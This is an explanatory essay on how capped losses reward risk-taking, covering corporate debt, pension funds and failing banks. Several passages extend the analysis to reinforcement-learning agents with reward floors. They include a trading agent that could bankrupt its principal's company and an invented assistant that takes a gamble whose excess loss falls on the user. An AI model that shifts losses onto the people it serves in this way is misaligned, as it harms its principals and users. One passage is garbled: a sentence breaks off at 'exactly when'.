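# Limited liability, reward floors and gambling for resurrection

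## Why does a cap on losses make risk attractive?

Limited liability caps a party's loss at a fixed amount, whatever the full loss is. In the standard case, from company law, someone who pays 1,000 for shares can lose that 1,000 but normally owes nothing more, even if the company collapses owing millions. A decision-maker in this position can gain from a gamble that is bad overall, because they keep all the winnings while someone else bears part of the losses. Economists know this incentive mainly from indebted firms and banks close to failure. The same reasoning applies to software agents that learn from rewards, if those rewards cannot fall below some lower bound.

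Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, compare the position of someone whose losses are capped to playing poker on money borrowed at a fixed interest rate, with only a very small stake of one's own to lose. A player who wins big repays the loan with interest and keeps the rest, while the lender bears any loss beyond the player's stake. Betting wildly therefore makes sense even for a player who doesn't enjoy it.

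### Debt, equity and reward

A firm can raise money by borrowing or by selling shares. Borrowing creates debt, a fixed sum that the firm owes its lenders, or creditors. They get no more than that sum however well the firm does. Selling shares raises equity, a claim on whatever remains after the creditors are paid. If the firm's assets fall short of its debts, the shareholders get nothing and the creditors bear the shortfall. A lender may also ask for collateral, property that the borrower forfeits if the loan isn't repaid.

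Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, write this down for a borrower who takes a loan B at interest rate r, pledges collateral C, and puts the money into a project that returns R. The borrower's net gain is

max(R − (1 + r)B, −C)

and the bank receives

min(R + C, (1 + r)B).

A borrower takes a loan of 100 at 10 per cent, with collateral of 20, and so owes 110. A project that returns exactly 110 pays the bank in full and leaves the borrower with no profit. A riskier project returns 60 or 160 with equal chance, which is still 110 on average. The borrower now either loses the collateral of 20 or gains 50, an average gain of 15. The bank gets 80 or 110, an average of 95. The borrower's and the bank's amounts add up to the project's return in both cases, so the riskier project moves an average of 15 from the bank to the borrower without creating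 any extra value.

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number, the reward, from a rule that a designer has written. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, such as a game or a conversation. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode (not to be confused with the return on a project). Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that early rewards count for more. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each action in each situation. The value of a situation under a policy is the expected return from there on. Training is a search for a policy with a high value.

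A reward floor is a lower bound on the reward an agent can receive. A designer may impose one by clipping large penalties, or it may come with the task. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study an agent with a budget b that its losses run down. The agent stops when the budget reaches zero, so in any one step it receives max(−b, R), where R is here the reward it would have received without the bound. This is the borrower's formula with the budget in place of the collateral, which is why they call the property limited liability. They also point out that if a trading agent bankrupts a company, the agent merely stops collecting rewards, while the human who deployed it may be liable for the debts. That human is the agent's principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts.

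### Spreading outcomes around the same mean

Let x be the true payoff of a choice, and let the decision-maker's loss be capped at c. The decision-maker then receives max(x, −c). On a graph with x along the bottom, this payoff is a flat line at height −c until x reaches −c, and then it rises one for one with x. A straight line between any two points on the graph never runs below it, which means the payoff is convex. The expected value of a convex payoff never falls, and can rise, when outcomes spread out around the same mean.

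Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, give "spread out" an exact meaning. They define a mean-preserving spread as a change that moves probability from the centre of a distribution to both tails without changing the mean. They prove that repeated spreads amount to adding noise. If X is the original gamble and Y the spread-out one, Y has the same distribution as X + Z, where Z averages zero whatever the value of X.

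The noise version makes the effect on a convex payoff easy to prove. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function f over a gamble is at least f of the gamble's average. Adding the noise turns each outcome x of the original gamble into a gamble whose average is still x, so the expected payoff E[f(x + Z)] is at least f(x). Averaging over all x gives E[f(Y)] ≥ E[f(X)], so a spread cannot lower the expected value of a floored payoff. Stiglitz and Weiss use the same convexity to prove that, at a given interest rate and among projects with the same mean, a firm will borrow only if its project is risky enough.

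Spreading outcomes around the same average raises the decision-maker's expected payoff only if some possible losses go past the floor, where its own losses stop. With a floor at −4, a gamble that pays +3 or −3 with equal chance is worth zero, the same as a certain zero, because neither outcome reaches the floor.

Variance, the usual statistical measure of dispersion, is therefore a poor guide. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that of two gambles with the same mean, the one with the larger variance need not be a mean-preserving spread of the other. With the floor still at −4, a gamble that pays +5 or −5 with equal chance has a mean of zero and a variance of 25, and the floor raises its value to 0.5. A gamble that pays −3 nine times in ten and +27 once in ten also has a mean of zero, but its variance is 81, and its value stays at zero because it never reaches the floor. A decision-maker under this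 floor prefers the gamble with the smaller variance.

The 1970 proof contained an error in the step that builds one gamble from another by successive spreads. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) found and repaired it in *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, a comment in the same journal, and showed that all the conclusions stand. Abe (2024) later gave a simpler construction for simple lotteries in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*.

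### When the floor changes the choice

Convexity settles the comparison between gambles with equal means. The more worrying case is a gamble with a lower mean than the safe option, and for that it helps to split the floored payoff in two:

max(x, −c) = x + max(−c − x, 0).

To check the equation, consider two cases. If x is at or above −c, the last term is zero and both sides equal x. If x is below −c, the last term is −c − x and both sides equal −c. The last term is the excess loss, the part of a loss below the floor, which the decision-maker does not bear. With a floor at −4 and a true payoff of −10, the excess loss is 6.

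In words, the decision-maker receives the true payoff plus a refund of the excess loss. Taking averages, the floored value of any option is its true expected value plus its expected excess loss. It follows that a decision-maker who maximises the expected amount received will choose a risky option over a safer one exactly when

A cap on losses makes risk attractive because the decision-maker doesn't bear any loss beyond the cap, which we call the excess loss. A decision-maker who maximizes their own expected payoff will therefore prefer a risky option to a safer one with a higher true expected value if the difference in expected excess loss between the two options is greater than the difference in true expected value.

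The risky option's advantage in excess loss has to be larger than its disadvantage in true value. This condition applies to gambles of any shape, as long as the averages exist. Jensen and Meckling derive the same inequality in market prices for an owner who sells bonds and then chooses between two investments. The worse investment raises the value of the owner's shares when it takes more value from the bondholders than the whole firm loses.

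The excess-loss term also appears in the theory of risk, where Rothschild and Stiglitz use a function of exactly this form in their proof. In effect, their conditions make a gamble Y riskier than a gamble X with the same mean if Y's expected excess loss is at least as large as X's at every possible floor. A floor adds this expected excess loss to the decision-maker's expected payoff, so that payoff is at least as high under Y as under X.

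Whether a floor on losses makes a bad gamble attractive depends on where the floor is. Suppose a safe option pays 2 for certain, and a risky one pays +10 or −10 with equal chance. The risky option's true expected value is zero, so without a floor it is worse by 2. With a floor at −c, for c between 0 and 10, it pays +10 or −c and is worth (10 − c)/2, which is more than 2 only when c is below 6.

| Loss stops at | Expected excess loss of the gamble | Gamble, as received | Safe option | Choice |
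|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | gamble |
| c = 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | indifferent |
| c = 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | safe |

At c = 8, the floor covers part of the loss, but not enough to offset the gamble's true average loss of 2. A floor alone therefore doesn't prove that the incentive is bad. At c = 4, the decision-maker takes the gamble and gains 1 on average. Whoever bears the excess loss loses 3 on average, so the two together lose 2, the gamble's true average loss.

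Once a loss passes the floor, its size no longer affects the decision. If the bad outcome changes from −10 to −1,000 and the floor stays at −4, the gamble's true expected value falls to −495. But the decision-maker still receives either +10 or −4, so they value the gamble at 3 and take it. This is arguably the worst feature of the arrangement, since the outcomes that matter most to everyone else have no influence on the choice.

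Jarne Ornia and colleagues give an invented example with an AI assistant. A user's accumulated satisfaction is 10, one round of conversation remains, and the user will leave if satisfaction runs out. A moderate answer pleases the user (+10) with probability 0.9 and displeases the user (−20) with probability 0.1, so its true expected value is 7. A very detailed answer pleases the user (+10) with probability 0.95 but has a 0.05 chance of −100, so its true expected value is 4.5. Because the assistant cannot lose more than the 10 it has, it values the moderate answer at 8 and the detailed one at 9, and picks the detailed one. This choice follows from the condition above, since the detailed answer's expected excess loss is 3.5 higher (4.5 against 1), while its true expected value is only 2.5 lower. The assistant would choose the moderate answer if the user's satisfaction were above 50.

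### Risk-neutral decision-makers

The decision-maker in these examples gambles without having a taste for risk. It is risk-neutral about what it receives, ranking options by their expected payoff and ignoring their spread. Stiglitz and Weiss assume that both borrowers and lenders are risk-neutral, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues stress that the objective they give their agents is risk-neutral on its face. The latter do call some of the resulting behaviour "risk-seeking", but warn that their use of the term differs from the usual one in economics. Without the floor, the same decision-maker would go back to the certain 2, whereas one that liked risk for its own sake might still gamble.

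The effect of a floor on losses can be hard to distinguish from a taste for risk. An observer who knows the true payoffs but not the floor will see someone turn down 2 for a gamble worth zero, and may well conclude that this person likes gambling. The mistake matters in practice because changing the decision-maker's attitude to risk requires different measures from changing where its losses stop.

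A cap on losses can also lead risk-averse people to gamble, though it has to be tighter. Suppose a decision-maker values a payoff x at √(x + 10), a standard risk-averse preference in which each further unit gained is worth a little less than the one before. With the floor at −4, this person just prefers the safe 2, which is valued at 3.464, to the gamble, valued at 3.461. Raising the floor to −1 increases the gamble's value to 3.74, so the person clearly prefers it.

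### When the floor does no harm

So far, x has been the true value of the choice to the principal. Sometimes the principal's own loss is capped at the same point as the agent's, leaving no excess loss for the principal to bear. For example, a laboratory might let a program test settings on a spare part worth 4. A bad setting destroys the part, so the laboratory loses 4 however far the setting missed. If the penalty for a destroyed part is also 4, the floored payoff is the true payoff. An even chance of gaining 10 or ruining the part is then worth 3 to the laboratory, which should want the program to prefer that gamble to a certain 2.

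The two floors need not match exactly for the agent and the principal to make the same choice. If the agent's loss is capped at 4 and the principal's at 5, the gamble is worth 2.5 to the principal, who would still choose it. They choose differently only when the principal stands to lose more than 6.

A company's owners may be content with an agent whose losses are capped at the same point as their own, since limited liability protects them too. Losses beyond that point then fall on third parties, either the company's creditors or people it has injured and cannot compensate.

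## Why would an indebted firm choose a worse project?

Limited liability lets the owners of an indebted company gain at their creditors' expense by replacing safe assets with riskier ones. Economists call this asset substitution, or risk shifting.

Suppose a firm owes its creditors 100, due in a year, and can carry out one of two projects that cost the same. The safe project yields 105 for certain. The risky project yields 160 or 20 with equal chance, an average of 90. With the risky project, the shareholders get 60 or nothing, and the creditors get 100 or 20.

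| | Safe project | Risky project, on average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 5 | 30 | +25 |
| Creditors | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Whole firm | 105 | 90 | −15 |

The shareholders do better with the worse project. Switching to it costs the creditors 40 on average. Of that, 15 disappears because the risky project yields less, and the shareholders receive the other 25. Jensen and Meckling write the same accounting in market values. If S is the value of the shares, B the value of the debt and V = S + B the value of the firm, with 1 for the safe project and 2 for the risky one, then

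S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂).

Here that is 25 = 40 − 15.

The incentive depends on how much the firm owes. If the debt is D, between 20 and 105, the safe project gives the shareholders 105 − D and the risky one gives them (160 − D)/2 on average. These are equal when the debt is 50, and shareholders prefer the risky project only when the debt is larger. If the firm owes 40, they prefer the safe project, which gives them 65 rather than 60, even though the risky project would leave the creditors short half the time.

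A lender can lead a firm to choose the risky project by charging a higher interest rate. Suppose a bank lends 48 at 10 per cent, so that the firm owes 52.8. The shareholders now prefer the risky project, and the bank can expect to get only 36.4 back. Stiglitz and Weiss gave this as one reason why banks may turn borrowers away instead of raising interest rates.

### Shares as an option on the firm

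A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price on a given date. In *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, Black and Scholes (1973) derived a formula for the value of this right and argued that the formula also applies to the shares of an indebted firm. As Jensen and Meckling explain, the shareholders can in effect buy the firm back from the creditors by paying off the debt. They do so if the firm is worth more than D on the due date, and otherwise they leave it to the creditors.

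Merton (1974), in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt*, developed this into a theory of what risky debt is worth. On the due date the creditors receive

min(V, D) = D − max(D − V, 0).

The last term is the payoff of a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price. The creditors have a safe claim to D, but they have also given the shareholders the right to hand over the firm instead of paying in full. This default put is the same as the excess loss in the previous section. In the firm above, the put is worth nothing with the safe project. With the risky project, it pays 80 if the project fails, so it is worth 40 on average, and the shares are worth 90 − 100 + 40 = 30.

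The option view gives a way to put a price on volatility, the standard deviation σ of the yearly change in the logarithm of the firm's value. With an interest rate of zero and debt due in T years, the formula for the shares is

S = V·N(d₁) − D·N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(V/D) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T), d₂ = d₁ − σ√T, and N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d.

Suppose a firm worth 105 owes 100 in a year. If its volatility is 10 per cent, its shares are worth about 7.1 and its debt 97.9. Raising the volatility to 40 per cent without changing the firm's value lifts the shares to about 18.9 and cuts the debt to 86.1. The shareholders would even accept an investment that raised the volatility this much but reduced the firm's value to 85, since their shares would then be worth about 8.3.

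Galai and Masulis (1976), in *The option pricing model and the risk factor of stock*, applied the formula to mergers and investment decisions. Jensen and Meckling warn that it doesn't strictly hold when the firm's value depends on how much debt it has, as it does when debt changes which project the owners choose. The formula can compare two given investments, as above, but to price the debt of a firm whose owners have yet to choose, a buyer first has to work out what they will do.

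### Creditors who see it coming

Creditors may foresee the owner's choice and pay less for the debt. Suppose the owner of the firm above offers to sell a promise to pay 100 in a year. Ignoring interest, risk-neutral buyers would pay 100 if they trusted the owner to choose the safe project. If they expect the owner to choose the risky one, they pay only 60, so on average they lose nothing.

The owner then bears the cost. The shares and the proceeds of the debt are together worth 60 + 30 = 90, instead of the 100 + 5 = 105 they would be worth if the buyers could count on the safe project. Jensen and Meckling call the missing 15 an agency cost of debt and conclude that the owner pays all of it if the buyers judge the incentive correctly. An owner would therefore spend up to 15 on a credible guarantee to choose the safe project. Covenants, which are conditions written into a loan, are one attempt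 at such a guarantee.

But charging for the risk doesn't remove the incentive. Once the owner has sold the debt, its price is fixed, and the owner still chooses between shares worth 5 and shares worth 30. The charge can also be too small. Creditors may see little risk in a firm that owes 100 and has assets worth 300, and so lend at a low interest rate. If bad luck later reduces the firm to the two projects above, the gamble becomes attractive and the creditors can no longer change their terms. Some creditors, such as bank depositors whose money the government insures, have little reason to charge for risk even at the start.

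Owners who expect to borrow again have a reason not to choose the worse project. Jensen and Meckling's single-period model leaves this out, though they acknowledged that an owner with a reputation for exploiting creditors can expect worse terms on the next loan. The reason weakens as the firm gets closer to failing, because an owner who doesn't expect to borrow again has little use for a good reputation.

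### Refusing a good project

Debt can also make a firm invest too little. Myers (1977), in *Determinants of corporate borrowing*, analysed this problem, now called debt overhang, in which shareholders refuse a good project because the creditors would collect the proceeds.

Suppose a firm owes 100 and its assets will certainly be worth 60. A new project needs 20 from the shareholders and will certainly return 30, creating 10 of value. But the firm would then have 90, all of which would go to the creditors. The shareholders refuse to fund the project because they would pay 20 and get nothing back.

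Those same shareholders would swap the existing assets of 60 for a gamble that returns 150 one time in four and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth only 37.5 on average, but it gives them an average of 12.5 where they had nothing. They would take the gamble but refuse the good project because the gamble risks assets that would otherwise go to the creditors, while the good project requires new money of their own.

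A firm in trouble that cuts its investment may be suffering from debt overhang rather than becoming more cautious. Gilje and Taillard (2017), in *Does Hedging Affect Firm Value?*, studied oil and gas firms whose hedges suddenly became less reliable. A hedge is a contract that offsets losses from price changes, and it protects a firm less well when the price in the contract stops tracking the price the firm receives. The affected firms invested less, sold assets and reduced their debt, and these effects were concentrated in firms that already had high debt. Gilje and Taillard conclude that hedging is valuable partly because it reduces the risk of underinvestment.

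### Managers who dislike risk

So far we have assumed that shareholders choose the project and care only about its average payoff, but in a large company managers choose. Jensen and Meckling note that a manager whose skills are specific to one firm may avoid a risk of bankruptcy that the shareholders would welcome, if the creditors would dismiss the management after a bankruptcy. Companies often pay managers in options on the company's shares. This makes the managers' pay convex, but it may not lead a risk-averse manager to take more risk.

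Consider a manager who values pay of x at √x. The company can take a safe project, which would make the manager's block of shares worth 100, or a risky one, which would make it worth 140 or 70 with equal chance. The risky project is better on average. The manager's choice depends on the form of the pay:

- A manager who owns the shares outright values the safe project at 10 and the risky one at 10.10, and chooses the risky one.
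- A manager who holds an option to buy the shares for 60 will gain 40 from the safe project, and 80 or 10 from the risky one. These are worth 6.32 and 6.05, so the manager chooses the safe project.
- If the option's purchase price is 100, the safe project pays nothing and the risky one pays 40 or nothing. The manager chooses the risky one.

At a purchase price of 60, the option is worth something in every outcome, so the floor under the manager's pay never applies. The option only makes the pay smaller and more sensitive to the share price. If the shares fall by 30, a manager who holds shares loses 30 per cent of their pay, while one who holds the option loses 75 per cent.

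Ross (2004) proved more generally, in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness*, that no pay schedule makes every risk-averse manager more willing to take risks. Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, modelled a risk-averse manager who holds a call option on the assets and can continuously adjust their volatility. As the asset value approaches zero, the manager chooses ever greater volatility. At other asset values, the manager sometimes chooses less volatility than when investing their own money, and giving the manager more options reduces it further. The proof about convex payoffs is still valid, but it concerns average pay, which a risk-averse manager does not try to maximise.

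In practice, options do seem to discourage at least one kind of caution, hedging. In *The causal effect of option pay on corporate risk management*, Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues (2016) studied a change in American accounting rules that required firms to count the options they granted as an expense. They found that oil and gas firms that had not been doing so cut their chief executives' option pay, and then hedged much more than firms that had granted no options or had already counted the expense voluntarily. This result is consistent with Ross's theorem, which shows only that no rule holds universally.

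### What firms do when debt is high

Gilje (2016) points out in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* that asset substitution is hard to test for, because outsiders can seldom see how risky a firm's investments are and because firms choose their own debt. A firm that plans to invest safely may borrow more for that reason, so a link between high debt and safe investment is by itself weak evidence against asset substitution.

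Some studies do find the pattern that Jensen and Meckling predicted. *Empirical Evidence on Corporate Risk‐Shifting* compares the operating risk of non-financial firms before and after they issue debt, assuming that any asset substitution is most likely right afterwards. Risk rises significantly, even after adjusting for industry-wide changes. It rises more at firms with low credit ratings and at firms that issue no further debt, which fits the argument about reputation. But firms may also issue debt because they are about to expand into something riskier, and their lenders may already have charged for that risk.

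Uncertainty normally gives a firm a reason to delay an investment, since it may learn that the project is bad. But shareholders who benefit from risk may want the firm to invest more when uncertainty is higher. In *Empirical evidence of risk shifting in financially distressed firms*, Eisdorfer (2008) used 40 years of data and found that distressed firms invested more when volatility was higher. This is indirect evidence for asset substitution, because it concerns how much the firms invested, not how risky their projects were.

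Gilje's own test measures how risky projects are. American oil and gas companies must report separately what they spend on exploratory wells, drilled to find new fields or reservoirs, and on development wells, drilled where they already know there is oil or gas. In Gilje's sample of 184 firms, 26.4 per cent of exploratory wells failed, against 4.3 per cent of development wells. A well takes only a month to a few months to drill, so a lucky find could rescue a struggling company in time, and this is where firms in trouble would be most likely to gamble.

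Firms with high debt put a smaller share of their capital spending into exploration, the opposite of gambling for resurrection. The working-paper version, Gilje (2015), covers 1997 to 2010, when the average firm put 32 per cent of its capital spending into exploration and related land. In years when a firm's debt was in the top quarter of the sample, that share was lower by 21.6 per cent of its average, or about 7 percentage points. In the year before a bankruptcy, it was lower by 23.8 per cent of the average, although the sample contains only 16 bankruptcies.

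Because firms choose their debt, Gilje used the collapses in energy prices in 1998 and 2008. In January 2008, oil futures for that December were priced at $94.05 a barrel, but the price turned out to be $41.12. Oil and gas prices fell by different amounts, so firms with similar debts could end up in very different positions depending on which fuel they held. The estimated probability of default rose from 0.03 to 0.44 among the firms hit hardest, and from 0.04 to 0.18 among comparison firms that had similar debts beforehand.

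The firms hit hardest then cut exploration's share of their spending by 75.3 per cent of the average level, relative to the comparison firms. Debt overhang alone doesn't easily explain this, because total investment afterwards was similar in both groups. Gilje also found no such difference around two placebo dates, 2001 and 2005, and no sign that changes in the value of a firm's reserves alone shifted the mix of drilling.

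This is strong evidence that distressed firms don't generally gamble, but weaker evidence against the incentive itself. The cuts were concentrated in firms with short-term debt, bank loans and tight financial covenants, whose lenders could watch them closely and would soon have to decide whether to lend again. Gilje cautions that firms were not randomly assigned to these groups, but the pattern suggests that lenders kept firms from acting on the incentive. His result is therefore a poor guide to how unmonitored borrowers behave.

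Some older work is consistent with this. Gilje cites Andrade and Kaplan (1998), who found no evidence of unusually risky investments by 31 firms in financial distress. He also cites a survey by Graham and Harvey (2001), in which chief financial officers ranked risk shifting as the least important factor in deciding how long their debt should run.

### Gambling with the pension fund

Researchers can also look for this behaviour in company pension funds, because outsiders can see how much of a fund is in shares and how much in bonds. In a defined-benefit plan, the company promises its employees a fixed pension and must make up any shortfall in the fund. In the United States, if the company goes bankrupt, a government insurer called the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation takes over the plan and pays the pensions up to a legal limit. A company close to bankruptcy could therefore put the fund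 into shares, benefit if they rise and leave the insurer with a larger shortfall if they fall.

Rauh (2009) found the reverse in *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management*. Companies with poorly funded pension plans and weak credit ratings held more of their pension assets in cash and government debt, and less in shares, than companies with well-funded plans and strong ratings. The same relation appeared within individual companies over time, so it doesn't merely reflect differences between cautious and bold companies. Rauh attributes it mainly to companies' wish to avoid the costs of financial distress.

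Later work suggests that the result depends on how severe the firm's financial trouble is. According to *Risk shifting in pension investment*, gambling with the pension fund is worthwhile only if the company is in distress and its plan is severely underfunded. Such companies allocate pension assets in a way consistent with risk shifting. The behaviour is weaker in the United Kingdom, where companies with riskier plans pay more for pension insurance.

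Ioannidou, Pinto and Wang (2026), in *Corporate Pension Risk-Taking in a Low Interest Rate Environment*, report that Rauh's relation weakened and eventually reversed in more recent years, as many plans became deeply underfunded. They caution that this trend could have other causes. For example, low interest rates worsen a plan's funding by making future pensions look more expensive today, but they may also make shares a better investment than bonds.

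To separate the two, Ioannidou and colleagues studied a 2012 American law that changed how companies calculate what their pension plans owe. The law raised the official ratio of a plan's assets to its obligations without changing the pensions themselves, and raised it more for some plans than for others. They compared plans that started with ratios between 80 and 85 per cent. The average ratio rose from 81 to 98.9 per cent in the half that gained more, and from 81 to 94.2 per cent in the other half. The two groups had followed parallel paths before the law. For each extra percentage point the law added to its ratio, a plan cut the share of its assets in equities by 0.31 percentage points and moved mostly into safe corporate and government bonds.

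Easing the pressure therefore made these plans more cautious, which suggests that the pressure had been making them take risks. Limited liability may not be the whole reason. The law left the true shortfall unchanged, but it cut the contributions companies had to make and moved their plans away from the 80 per cent mark, below which those contributions jump. A company that did not intend to leave losses to the insurer might still have gambled to stay above that mark. Plans whose sponsors had high debts and a high probability of default moved further into bonds, which is better evidence for risk shifting because these companies were the most likely to leave a shortfall for someone else.

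## Do failing banks gamble for resurrection?

Banks seem the most likely firms to gamble for resurrection, which means taking a poor gamble when close to failure because only a win would save them. Watchful lenders probably restrained the oil firms that Gilje studied. But most of a bank's lenders are its depositors, and in many countries a government insurer repays them, up to a limit, if the bank fails. Insured depositors have little reason to ask what the bank does with their money, or to demand more interest as the bank becomes riskier.

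An ordinary firm that owes more than it owns soon runs short of cash because nobody will lend to it, but an insolvent bank can keep taking insured deposits, and pay the interest on old deposits out of new ones, until a regulator closes it. In *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks*, Martin, Puri and Ufier tracked the daily balance of every account at one distressed bank. Uninsured depositors left after bad news from the regulator, but government guarantees slowed the outflow, and large sums of new money came in at the same time.

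The same difference appears over a much longer period. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the balance sheets of about 37,000 American banks since 1863, more than 5,000 of which failed. Before the United States introduced federal deposit insurance in the 1930s, a failing bank lost an average of 13 per cent of its deposits between its last published accounts and its failure. Since then, the average has been 2 per cent.

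### Deposit insurance as a put option

The creditors of an ordinary firm have in effect given its shareholders a put option on the firm. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, applied this to banks. If a bank owes insured depositors D and its assets turn out to be worth V, the insurer pays

max(D − V, 0).

The depositors now have a safe claim, and the insurer has taken over the put and with it the excess loss.

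The option formula from the previous section gives the value of this guarantee. Suppose a bank owes 100, due in a year, and the interest rate is zero.

| Value of the bank's assets | Guarantee at 5% volatility | Guarantee at 10% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 105 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

A bank with assets of 115 gains only 0.4 by doubling its volatility, while a bank with assets of 100 gains 2.0. The difference is due to capital, the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts. Losses use up the shareholders' capital before they reach the insurer, so a bank that has lost its capital has the most to gain from risk.

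Lenders who foresee the extra risk charge more for it, but the American deposit insurer charged all banks the same rate until the early 1990s, so a bank could double its volatility without paying a higher premium.

### The savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, were American lenders that took insured deposits and made long mortgage loans at fixed interest rates. When interest rates rose steeply around 1980, the thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. Many were soon insolvent if their mortgages were valued at market prices. Their insurer lacked the money to repay all their depositors, and regulators let many insolvent thrifts stay open. Congress meanwhile raised the limit on insured deposits to $100,000 and gave thrifts more freedom to make commercial loans.

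An insolvent thrift could therefore raise insured money quickly and lend it to property developers. If the developments succeeded, the thrift might become solvent again, but if they failed, the insurer owed more. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) cites Benston and Kaufman's (1997) description of "zombie" thrifts that paid above-market rates for deposits and charged below-market rates on loans. This made it hard for solvent thrifts to earn a profit.

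Curry and Shibut (2000) estimate in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* that the crisis cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. The total is a poor measure of the damage from gambling because the thrifts had already lost a great deal on their old mortgages before they made any new bets, and some owners were doing something other than gambling.

### Looting

Akerlof and Romer (1993) argue in *Looting* that the owners of some thrifts made money by bankrupting them. These owners paid themselves more than their thrifts were worth and left the debts to the deposit insurer.

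Suppose a thrift's shares would be worth 2 under honest management. The accounting rules let the owners report a large profit on a new loan immediately and pay themselves 5 in dividends from that profit. They gain by making the loan even if it is certain to lose 50 later, because they will already have taken their 5. Owners profit from looting whenever they can extract more before the thrift fails than their shares would be worth under honest management.

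Some property loans suited this purpose well. A thrift would lend a developer enough to cover the building, the thrift's own fee and the first few years of interest. It then collected the fee and interest from the money it had lent, and reported both as income. However bad the project was, the loan could not fall into arrears until the money for interest ran out.

A gambler profits only if the bet pays off, so the bet must have some chance of success, whereas a looter can profit even if the loan is never repaid, provided that it looks profitable for long enough. The two are hard to tell apart afterwards, since both leave an insolvent bank with a portfolio of terrible loans. Heavy losses alone are therefore not enough to show that the owners were gambling for resurrection.

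### Franchise value

A bank that fails also loses its future profits, which economists call its franchise value or charter value. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that the fear of losing these profits had offset the incentive to take risks that deposit insurance creates. When competition reduced the profits, banks had less to lose and took more risk.

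A hypothetical bank owes insured depositors 100. Its safe assets will be worth 102, while a risky alternative will be worth 120 or 70 with equal chance, an average of 95. If only this year's payoff counted, shareholders would get 2 from the safe assets and 10 on average from the risky ones, so they would gamble. If the bank also has a franchise value of F when it survives, the safe choice is worth 2 + F and the gamble 10 + F/2, so shareholders prefer the safe choice if F is more than 16.

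Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) model this comparison in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*. In their model, a bank stays prudent if the immediate gain from gambling is no greater than the franchise value it would lose if the gamble failed, multiplied by the chance of failure. Requiring banks to hold more capital discourages gambling by putting more of the shareholders' own money at stake. But capital costs more than deposits, so the requirement also reduces future profits and therefore franchise value, which makes gambling more attractive. They therefore argue for combining capital requirements with limits on deposit interest rates to preserve those profits.

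Franchise value has the opposite effect once the safe choice leads to certain failure. Suppose F is 30. In the example above, the safe choice is worth 32 and the gamble 25, so the bank is cautious. If the safe assets will be worth only 98 and the regulator closes any bank that can't repay its depositors, the safe choice is worth nothing. The gamble is still worth 25, and 15 of that is the even chance of keeping the franchise. (In reinforcement learning, an agent's continuation value, its expected future reward if it goes on acting, plays a similar part.)

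The shareholders of this second bank could also keep it open by putting in 2 of their own money instead of gambling. That would leave them with 30 − 2 = 28, which is more than the gamble is worth. They would prefer the gamble only if the shortfall were more than 5 or if they couldn't raise the money. The theory therefore predicts that many banks in moderate trouble will cut their risks or raise capital, and that gambling will be most common among banks that can't be saved any other way.

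### Banks in distress

Most distressed banks become more cautious, according to Ben-David and colleagues. They used quarterly reports from 15,915 American commercial banks in 1985–1994 and 8,131 in 2005–2014. They classed a bank as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth on two measures, its capital as a share of its assets and its Z-score. The Z-score is the number of standard deviations by which earnings would have to fall short to wipe out the bank's capital.

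In both periods, a distressed bank raised its capital ratio over the following year by about 0.8 percentage points relative to other banks. In the earlier period, its assets shrank by 8.2 per cent, its loans by 8.7 per cent and its deposits by 9.2 per cent relative to other banks. It also cut dividends by roughly a quarter, whereas an owner who planned to gamble or loot would want to take money out before the bank failed.

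Distressed banks in this sample did not bid for deposits as the zombie thrifts had. According to coefficients that Ben-David and colleagues presented at a conference, the interest rate distressed banks paid fell by about 2.6 per cent relative to other banks, for example from 5 to 4.87 per cent. The sample consists of commercial banks, so this finding doesn't refute Benston and Kaufman's account of the thrifts.

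Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen (2012), in *On risk, leverage and banks*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They used 42,467 quarterly observations of American banks between 1993 and 2010 and measured a bank's risk by how much its return on assets had varied over the last five quarters. Risk was higher after a bank's share price fell, and at banks with more provisions for bad loans. The response to falling share prices became stronger among highly indebted banks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008.

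Their evidence on share prices fits the option theory closely. Riskier banks had more valuable shares only if their liabilities exceeded about 97 per cent of their assets. Above about 92 per cent, riskier banks tended to have worse short-term credit ratings. We would expect this pattern if risk moved value from creditors to shareholders, but it only shows what shareholders would gain from risk, not whether managers deliberately chose it.

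### Volatile earnings and risky choices

Part of the disagreement may come from measuring risk by the volatility of earnings. Suppose a bank earns 0.3 per cent of its assets every quarter, except for one quarter in which old loans go bad and it loses 1 per cent. The standard deviation of its earnings over five quarters rises from zero to 0.58 percentage points, although the bank has made no new bets. Its share price will probably have fallen too. A researcher who compares share prices with volatility could mistake the loss on old loans for new risk-taking.

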